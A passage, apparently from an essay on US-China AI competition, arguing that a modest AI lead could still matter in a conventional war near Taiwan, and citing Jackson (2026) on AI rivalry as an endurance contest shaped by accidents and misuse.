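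| The rival does not attack first | Rarely in doubt, since a small lead is a weak reason for war | Needed throughout the period when the rival can see what is coming |

A modest lead can still matter a great deal in a conventional war. Nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade China or the United States, but they don't determine who would win a naval battle near Taiwan. The country ahead when such a battle happens may not be the one that built the best model first. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI competition is also a marathon, in which accidents and misuse count against the gains. A country that falls behind early could therefore pull ahead later by coping better when its AI fails.
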